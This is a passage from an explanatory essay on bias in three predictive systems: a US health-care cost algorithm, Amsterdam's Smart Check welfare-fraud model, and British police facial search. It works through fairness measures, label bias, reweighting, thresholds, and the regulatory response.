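Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work. They also point to discrimination and to mistrust between patients and doctors. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

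A simple comparison of average spending would have hidden this. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients, because they were sicker.

### How every fairness measure can pass

Testing an algorithm against the wrong outcome can completely mislead an auditor. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In each group, 200 people will have high medical costs next year, and the algorithm flags 200 people, 160 of them correctly.

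In group A, the people with high costs are exactly the people who are seriously ill. In group B, 400 people are seriously ill, but only half of them receive enough treatment to have high costs. Of the 40 people in group B whom the algorithm wrongly flagged as having high costs, 10 are seriously ill.

| | Group A, judged by cost | Group B, judged by cost | Group A, judged by illness | Group B, judged by illness |
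|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost, or seriously ill | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 160 | 160 | 170 |
| Of these, missed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 230 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |

When judged by cost, the algorithm satisfies demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive values. It is also calibrated, since in both groups 80 per cent of flagged people and 5 per cent of unflagged people have high costs. The conflict that arose over COMPAS is absent because both groups have the same base rate of high costs. But the algorithm misses 20 per cent of the sick people in group A and 57.5 per cent in group B.

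A more accurate model of cost would widen this gap. A model that predicted cost perfectly would flag exactly the 200 costly people in each group, so it would miss none of the sick people in group A but half of those in group B.

### What an audit would have missed

The algorithm selected too few Black patients given how sick they were, but an audit of selection rates alone would have suggested that it favoured them. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold. An auditor would have needed data on patients' health to detect the shortfall.

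Standard accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem either. When the Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost.

The model predicted cost, but its users thought it measured need. A regulator who established this could have caught the problem by checking whether equally sick people cost the same in each group. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on its own national data and got the same result, so it had the data needed to find the problem.

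Predicting cost was a plausible choice, because the programmes aim partly to save money and insurers keep precise spending records for everyone they cover. Developers can therefore easily introduce this kind of bias without noticing.

Doctors could have corrected for errors in the scores, because they had additional information about their patients and many enrolments depended on their judgement. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the actual share. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors therefore removed little of the bias, although administrative rules about eligibility also affected who enrolled.

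### The repair and what remained

In the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company changed the algorithm's target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same data, training process and inputs, which still excluded race. The new target reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This was a first experiment, and the researchers hoped to include further improvements in a later version of the product.

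Back at the hospital, they also trained three models of their own to compare targets. For each, they looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
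| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last target works better for a hospital that wants to reach the sickest patients, and it also nearly doubles the Black share. But it covers about a quarter less spending, which is a drawback if the hospital wants to reach the most expensive patients. The best target therefore depends on the programme's purpose, which cannot be determined from data.

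No target is a perfect measure of need. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that substandard care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis in medical data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that clinicians' judgement and limited resources can affect which diagnosis a patient receives. The 84 per cent reduction is measured in recorded conditions, so it also leaves out any illness that doctors missed.

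In the invented example, suppose that doctors have diagnosed all 200 sick people in group A and 360 of the 400 in group B. A perfect predictor of diagnoses would miss 10 per cent of the sick people in group B, far fewer than the 50 per cent that a perfect predictor of cost missed. But an auditor who checked the predictions against diagnoses would find no errors, because the 40 people missed have not been diagnosed.

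Physical measurements depend less on diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whom someone has tested, and they can also be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can overestimate it in patients of colour. The patients who would gain most from extra care are not necessarily the sickest, so even a perfect measure of illness would not identify them. Labels that record a person's suspicion, as in Amsterdam's welfare investigations, are even more subjective.

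### Can researchers detect a bad label?

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much label bias matters compared with other flaws in data. They took seven datasets, including chest X-rays and images of skin conditions, and altered the training data. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm. Collecting more records from Black patients would therefore not have repaired the cost algorithm, because the new records would have contained the same low spending. Label bias is also hard to find in practice, because a hospital has only the labels in its files and, unlike Ceccon and colleagues, no unaltered set to compare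 them with.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. For each possible target, their method estimates how many records a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each racial group. A large difference suggests that the target selects different kinds of patients in the two groups. They tested the method on 1,024 health-care claims records with equal numbers of Black and white patients. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for the two groups differed clearly when the target was total cost, but not detectably when it was chronic conditions.

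A developer could run this test before building a full model, so it would be a useful early warning. But it can only compare the targets someone thinks to include, and a small difference between groups does not prove that a target measures need. Gulamali and colleagues also tried it on a problem that Obermeyer and colleagues had already solved.

### US rules and their status in 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. The department cites the study of the cost algorithm in its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024). Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other organisations covered by the rule have also had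 to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected traits as inputs and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

This duty starts with a tool's inputs, but the cost algorithm's fault was in its target. A hospital would have had to identify the algorithm because it used age and sex, neither of which caused the problem. HHS chose not to require hospitals to identify every tool that measures race indirectly, or to obtain developers' training data. If a hospital knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, HHS expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer. The rule therefore works better for making hospitals respond to a published study than for uncovering a bias nobody has reported.

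*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), guidance from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, has the same emphasis. It suggests, for example, testing whether a tool's output changes with the race entered. That test would catch a kidney-function formula that gives different results for "Black" and "non-Black" patients, but the cost algorithm would pass because race is not one of its inputs. The guidance also suggests audits under real conditions and review by a qualified person, but requires neither.

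In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force, including the one on decision tools. However, the American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that HHS's intentions on enforcement were unclear, because the department had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising.

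The legal basis for challenging a neutral algorithm has also weakened. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether an unintentionally biased algorithm can still violate Section 1557.

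HHS argues that liability for unequal effects pushed institutions towards racial balancing. NHeLP, a health-law advocacy group that opposed a similar change at the Justice Department, argues that without this liability, discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to find and remedy. The cost algorithm supports NHeLP's argument. There was no evidence that anyone intended to disadvantage Black patients, so the algorithm would probably have passed a test of intent. The repair changed only what the algorithm predicted and kept race out of the inputs, so it did not require racial balancing.

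## Amsterdam's welfare check: bias removed in testing and reversed in use

Outsiders found the problems with COMPAS and the health-care algorithm only after institutions were using them. Amsterdam tested its own algorithm for bias before using it, found a good deal, and removed most of the bias it targeted. When the city tried the algorithm on live welfare applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction.

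Amsterdam began designing the algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019, when Dutch welfare software already had a bad reputation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the national government used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, Amsterdam had also been one of more than a hundred municipalities that used the Fraud Scorecard over two decades. This spreadsheet counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

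When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and refers anything suspicious to the enforcement department. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors more often. It also wanted the model to treat vulnerable groups fairly.

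### Fifteen inputs, none of them nationality

The model's workings are unusually well known because the city released the code when journalists asked for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the newsroom tested the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote the tests, city staff ran them, and the reporters received totals for each group. The city could not reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly, but the conclusions were the same.

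Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the score, and then adds up the contributions. A caseworker can see, for example, how much an applicant's number of past addresses raised the score. The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, income, assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged every application scoring above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

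The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had judged more than half of these "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

None of the inputs was a protected trait. The city left out gender and nationality and avoided obvious proxies such as postal codes. It also dropped age after criticism from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients.

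The first version was still biased, and the remaining inputs could act as proxies. In a hypothetical example, half of the non-Dutch applicants and a fifth of the Dutch ones have had four or more addresses, and past investigators found more errors among people with many addresses. A model that flags everyone with four or more addresses will flag non-Dutch applicants two and a half times as often as Dutch ones, even though it has no record of nationality. Several weak clues together can identify a group much better than any one of them, so checking the inputs one at a time is not enough. An explainable model does not solve this, because its curve for addresses shows how the number of addresses affects the score but not which groups tend to have many.

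Label bias may also have contributed, if investigators had been quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch person's file. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, similarly warned Guo and colleagues about training on historical data.

### One table, opposite verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published the top four rows of this table for the first model. The last two follow from them.

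| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Base rate | 60% | 47% |
| False negative rate | 41% | 56% |

Dividing 17.68 by 43.88 gives the share of the non-Dutch group with nothing to investigate, which is 40 per cent. The base rate of investigation-worthy cases in that group was therefore 60 per cent. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so these figures probably describe a test sample of past investigations and not ordinary applicants.

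As with COMPAS, a Dutch and a non-Dutch applicant could each use this table to argue that the model was biased against them, and both would be right. The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often, including 44 per cent of those whose applications had nothing wrong with them, compared with 26 per cent of Dutch applicants in the same position. But 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged had nothing to investigate, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, so a flag on a Dutch applicant rested on weaker evidence.

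The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. It had considered how groundless investigations affect people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly about the model's efficiency.

This measure has a practical advantage, which is that the city needs to investigate only the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also have to know how many of the others had nothing wrong with their applications. But the measure depends on the base rate:

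wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, it would have fully met its own standard. But with a base rate of 60 per cent, the false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch people whose applications were in order would have been more likely to be flagged.

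These gaps do not establish whether the city discriminated in the legal sense. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far measures of such gaps overlap with the legal test. According to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts concludes that the measures can show the size of a difference, but not whether it is justified or which population is the right comparison.

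### Reweighting the past

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

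The team responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. A model learns by reducing its total error over the training cases, and an error on a case with a weight of 2 adds twice as much to the total as an error on a case with a weight of 1. One common way to choose the weights is to work out how many cases of each kind there would be if nationality made no difference, and divide that by the actual number. Here it is with invented figures for 1,000 past cases:

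| | Actual cases | Cases if nationality made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

In the actual cases, 45 per cent of the Western group and 60 per cent of the non-Western group were worth investigating. Weighting makes the share 51 per cent in both groups. The developers then retrain the model. If having many addresses used to predict that a case was worth investigating partly because non-Western applicants often had many, it now predicts this less strongly, and its curve flattens. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights for the same four kinds of case as in the table.

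The model still does not receive anyone's nationality, but its developers need that information to set the weights and test the result, so a city that had deleted nationality from all its files could not have done either.

Reweighting treats the whole difference between the groups' past labels as something to remove. That is sensible if investigators had been biased against non-Western applicants, but it teaches the model something false if those applicants really did have more errors in their files, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. No one can tell from the labels alone which was the case. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) tested the method on standard datasets, including the COMPAS records, and found that the reduction in bias depended on the type of model and the protected trait.

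In Amsterdam it did what the team wanted. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

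The city had not tried to correct other biases, and men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap grew after reweighting. The city did not notice because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. It is unclear why the gap grew. The model may have learned less from inputs linked to nationality and so relied more on others that happen to distinguish parents, such as housing.

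Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had similarly warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. They would have been hard to detect in the later pilot, when nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check. Dividing those applications by sex, parenthood, Western or non-Western nationality and three age bands would have produced 24 groups with an average of 67 applications each, too few to find anything but a very large gap.

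### Must one gap widen when another narrows?

Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after reweighting, and argues that this was mathematically inevitable. It compares reducing bias to a game of whack-a-mole, saying that a reduction by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". This overstates the impossibility proof, which rules out exact equality on all the measures but does not prevent a developer from narrowing several gaps together.

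The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose an official had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. Correct and wrong flags would have fallen in the same proportion, with these results:

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 5.2 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.1 points |
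| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 0.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |

Four gaps narrow and none widens. If the official then moved a fifth of the remaining flags to other non-Dutch applicants picked at random, the gap in false discovery rates would narrow too, leaving every gap smaller than at the start.

This would be a bad way to run a welfare office because the official would treat applicants differently based on their nationality, some applicants would escape investigation by chance, and the city would miss more errors. Better information could narrow the gaps without these drawbacks. For example, another input that helped the model identify Dutch applicants with real errors would lower the false discovery rate for Dutch applicants, which was the higher of the two.

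So the gap in false discovery rates grew because of the method and data the city used, and this was not inevitable. The same is true of the harm to parents, since no theorem implies that treating nationalities more equally must make a model less fair to people with children. Developers who have already got as much as possible out of their data will often face such trade-offs, but whether they have reached that point must be checked in each case.

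### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the Algorithm Register lists the dates as April to July. An enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating before a colleague began a full investigation. Another employee made the final decision on benefits. The city also trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias.

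The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had hoped for fewer investigations but got more, and the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, would have liked about another 12 months to test and refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating.

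### Why did the bias reverse?

The training data explains the extra investigations. It came from past investigations, and about half of the cases were investigation-worthy, a much higher share than among ordinary applicants. In training, a score of 0.56 corresponded to 56 investigation-worthy people for every 44 others. If only 7 per cent of applicants need investigating, there are about 13 others for each investigation-worthy person, compared with about one in training, so the same score corresponds to 56 for every 585. An applicant at the 0.56 threshold would then have had about a 9 per cent chance of being investigation-worthy. To raise that chance to 56 per cent, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

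Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. But everyone faced the same threshold, so its being too low does not readily explain why the wrong flags shifted from men to women and from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants.

The change in population seems a better explanation, but only some kinds of change could have had this effect. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that false positive and false negative rates stay the same if base rates change between training and use but the characteristics of people with the same true outcome in the same group do not. Selection rates and predictive values can still change, and so can the wrongly flagged share that Amsterdam had chosen.

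In Amsterdam this drift would probably have left non-Dutch applicants worse off, whereas the pilot found that Dutch applicants were worse off. In the earlier scenario, the wrongly flagged share in the test sample is 13.70 per cent for both groups, and the false positive rates are 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones. If the base rate falls to 7 per cent in both groups, the wrongly flagged shares rise to about 32 and 24 per cent. If the team had balanced the shares on recent applications, where base rates were presumably already low, even doubling the base rate in one group would have made little difference.

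If a difference in population caused the reversal, the applicants must have differed in other ways. The people in the training data had been investigated because somebody suspected them. If caseworkers tended to suspect Dutch and non-Dutch applicants for different reasons, the investigated members of each group were unusual in different ways, and patterns the model learned from them might not have held for everyone else. The pilot also covered only a few months of 2023, whereas the earlier test covered almost a year.

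Subjective labels could have changed the result even if the model stayed the same. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee decides there was nothing to investigate. Employees who judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly would confirm more flags on them, so the wrong flags would seem to fall mainly on Dutch applicants. But staff also judged the flags in the earlier test and found that the errors fell mostly on non-Dutch applicants. Subjective labels can therefore explain the reversal only if staff had changed their standards or judged differently because the cases were live.

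Chance may explain some of it. Suppose half of the pilot's 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women (80 men and 98 women), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men and 24.4 per cent of the women, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in thirty. The city was also comparing several pairs of groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap was due to chance.

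Overcorrection could explain why Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones in the pilot, but it does not so easily explain why women fared worse than men, because nobody had reweighted the data by sex. Unrepresentative training data and chance seem the most likely causes of the reversal between men and women, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish between them.

### Failure, or a safeguard that worked?

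Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that a system can fail even when its makers follow all the advice about responsible AI. Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. De Zwart said that the city had used every tool available and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council had reached a similar view in March 2022, when it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that running an algorithm on every application was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent were fraudulent. This objection would apply even if the model had been completely unbiased.

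The outcome also supports a more favourable view, because the city set itself a fairness standard, opened the model to outsiders, tried it on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were bad. Few others had done as much. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its own for bias. Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and found out within months that its model did not work.

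The favourable view is right about the monitoring, but the tests before launch had misled the city by giving officials good reason to believe that the model was fair and more accurate than their staff. Smart Check would have met a law that required only a bias test before launch, and a city that relied on that test could have gone on wrongly flagging women more often than men for years. Weerts told Cursor that one can only really determine discrimination once it has happened, which supports starting small and continuing to test after launch.

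Stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, who were also biased. While developing the model, the city had checked whom its staff wrongly flagged, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones. During the pilot, the model was biased in the same directions, but it had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Guo and colleagues that ending the project was "a bit like no decision", because the old process has its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases, then postponed it several times.

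Amsterdam conceded in a letter to its council from about 2024 (*Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that it cannot prevent bias, because everyone has some. A second employee checks each decision on an application. Complaints are unlikely to expose bias that this check misses, because applicants cannot see how often the city wrongly investigates other people. The city received 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how its welfare and employment staff had treated people, and since 2020 it had recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the subject description.

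The letter also announced a trial in which enforcement staff would investigate some people at random, alongside those who had aroused suspicion. Random checks would show how common errors are in each group among people nobody suspects, which the city could not learn from the caseworkers' files or Smart Check's training data. They would also mean investigating more people with nothing wrong in their files, which the city had built Smart Check to avoid.

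## British police face search: unequal false matches and the choice of threshold

Amsterdam could never be sure how often Smart Check was wrong, because whether a welfare application was "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of opinion. Errors in a face search are easier to count, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. British police use face search to identify suspects. Britain's national measurement laboratory tested how often it picks the wrong people and found that it did so far more often for some groups than for others. Police chiefs found a way to reduce these errors, then dropped it within about a month because it produced fewer leads.

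### How the search works

An officer starts with a photograph of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which show people police have detained. It gives each comparison a similarity score, then lists the highest-scoring photographs above a threshold as possible matches.

The software may fail to list a suspect who is in the database, and anyone it lists when the suspect isn't there is a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return at least one person. A false match harms someone who was once in custody and looks like the person in the suspect photograph, and who may now become a suspect.

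### False matches by group

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the police software, which Cognitec makes. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database and 3,513 for volunteers who were. The table gives false positive identification rates, with the number of volunteers in brackets. The total includes 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity.

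| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women (60) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men (51) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women (53) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men (45) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women (82) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men (86) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
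| Everyone (401) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| True matches found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 5.5 per cent for Black people overall, but 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

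The figure of 9.9 per cent is rough because the test included only 60 Black women. The laboratory's standard error suggests that the true rate for similar photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. The ratio between Black and white women, almost 100 to 1, is even less certain because it depends on very few false matches among white women, but chance can't explain the gap between the two groups.

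At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, so the gap in false matches between groups disappeared. However, the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people who were in the database, compared with 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people. Being missed does a suspect little harm, but it may matter to the victim of the crime.

These gaps arise because the software is worse at telling some people apart, not because of base rates, which partly caused the gaps with COMPAS. No theorem prevents a developer from fixing the software.

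### A higher threshold, for about a month

Wilding and Boffey, citing police documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

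How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads were right. Suppose that the higher threshold was 0.90 and that real searches went as well as the laboratory's. Then the software would have found 92 per cent of the true matches and returned nobody else. Since 14 per cent of searches returned a result at that threshold, about 15 per cent would have had a true match to find. At the old threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned a result, and about 41 of those would have returned only wrong people. Raising the threshold would therefore have lost the police about one correct lead per 100 searches and spared them about 41 wrong ones.

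Real searches probably go worse than that, because a blurred CCTV image can lower the score of a true match, whereas the laboratory's photographs were in focus and showed the whole face. If the higher threshold found only half of the true matches and still returned no wrong ones, the police would have lost 14 correct leads per 100 searches along with 28 wrong ones. In that case the forces had a serious complaint, since some of those leads would have identified violent offenders. The published figures give the number of possible matches, not the number of correct ones, so they don't show which account is closer to the truth.

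The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that at the police's setting the software finds the true match in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software did this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If police use one of those, the false match rate for Black women in the test was at least about 10 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

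The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not challenge the reversal because it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had by then known about it for more than a year.

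### A year of searches

Police run around 25,000 searches of the database each month, or 300,000 a year. Nobody knows how many of these are for people whose photographs are in it. If half are, and the laboratory's overall rates apply, a year looks like this:

| Threshold | True matches missed | Searches that return only wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12,150 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 3,900 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 4,050 |
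| 0.75 | 750 | 19,650 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 48,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 8,250 suspects and adds 300 searches that return only wrong people, a trade-off many people would accept. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds another 750 suspects and adds 15,600 such searches, about 21 for each extra suspect. The police might think even that worthwhile for a murder, but it is hard to defend for shoplifting, and a single national threshold means the same trade-off for both.

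The real numbers could be much higher, because the national database has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test had, and each extra photograph could show a lookalike. Recent inspection figures also suggest this. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the police inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches by UK police in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. If half of those searches were for people in the database, and the software found 99 per cent of them, then about 71,000 searches returned only the wrong people. If 70 per cent were for people in the database, the number would be about 14,000. Both numbers would be higher if the software found fewer true matches in poor photographs.

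The National Physical Laboratory also estimated whose photographs would come up wrongly if police searched for suspects in the same proportions as they make arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9 per cent of the top-ranked wrong candidates but only 1 per cent of the arrests the laboratory used. White men made up 29 per cent of the wrong candidates and 69 per cent of the arrests. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, because the test database held as many photographs of Black women as of white men. The national database presumably holds far more photographs of white men, and so more lookalikes for white suspects.

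The laboratory found that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the software's bias. If police search disproportionately for young Black men, the wrong candidates will also be disproportionately young Black men. A bias test of the algorithm can't detect this, because it happens even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

### Can an officer reject a lookalike?

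The Home Office relies on people to catch these errors. A trained operator compares the photographs, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. Police must treat the result as intelligence rather than evidence, and look for other support before acting on it.

This safeguard surely removes many wrong candidates, but the laboratory did not test it. If officers reject 95 per cent of them, about 200 of the example's 4,050 searches that return only wrong people at a threshold of 0.80 would still lead the police to an innocent person. If officers are equally good at rejecting wrong candidates from every group, the ratio between the groups stays the same. To remove the disparity, they would have to be better at judging the faces on which the software does worst.

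It is hard for an officer to spot a false match, because the search has already picked out the people who are hardest to tell from the suspect. In everyday life a strong resemblance is good evidence of identity, since we compare a face only with those of people we know. Among 19 million photographs, there may be several strangers who look just as similar. Most wrong candidates in the laboratory's test belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph, so an officer can't rule out many of them by sex, ethnicity or rough age. One pair of volunteers were identical twins, and the software gave their photographs scores typical of two pictures of one person.

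Automation bias may also make an officer less inclined to look for differences. The second check is not fully independent either, because the investigating officer knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match.

The inspectorate found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and did too few further checks, CaraComp reports. It also found that police do not always record their searches. Without a record, nobody can tell why someone became a suspect, or count how often officers reject possible matches from each group. The data protection regulator made 107 recommendations to five forces it audited, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

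### Wrongful arrests

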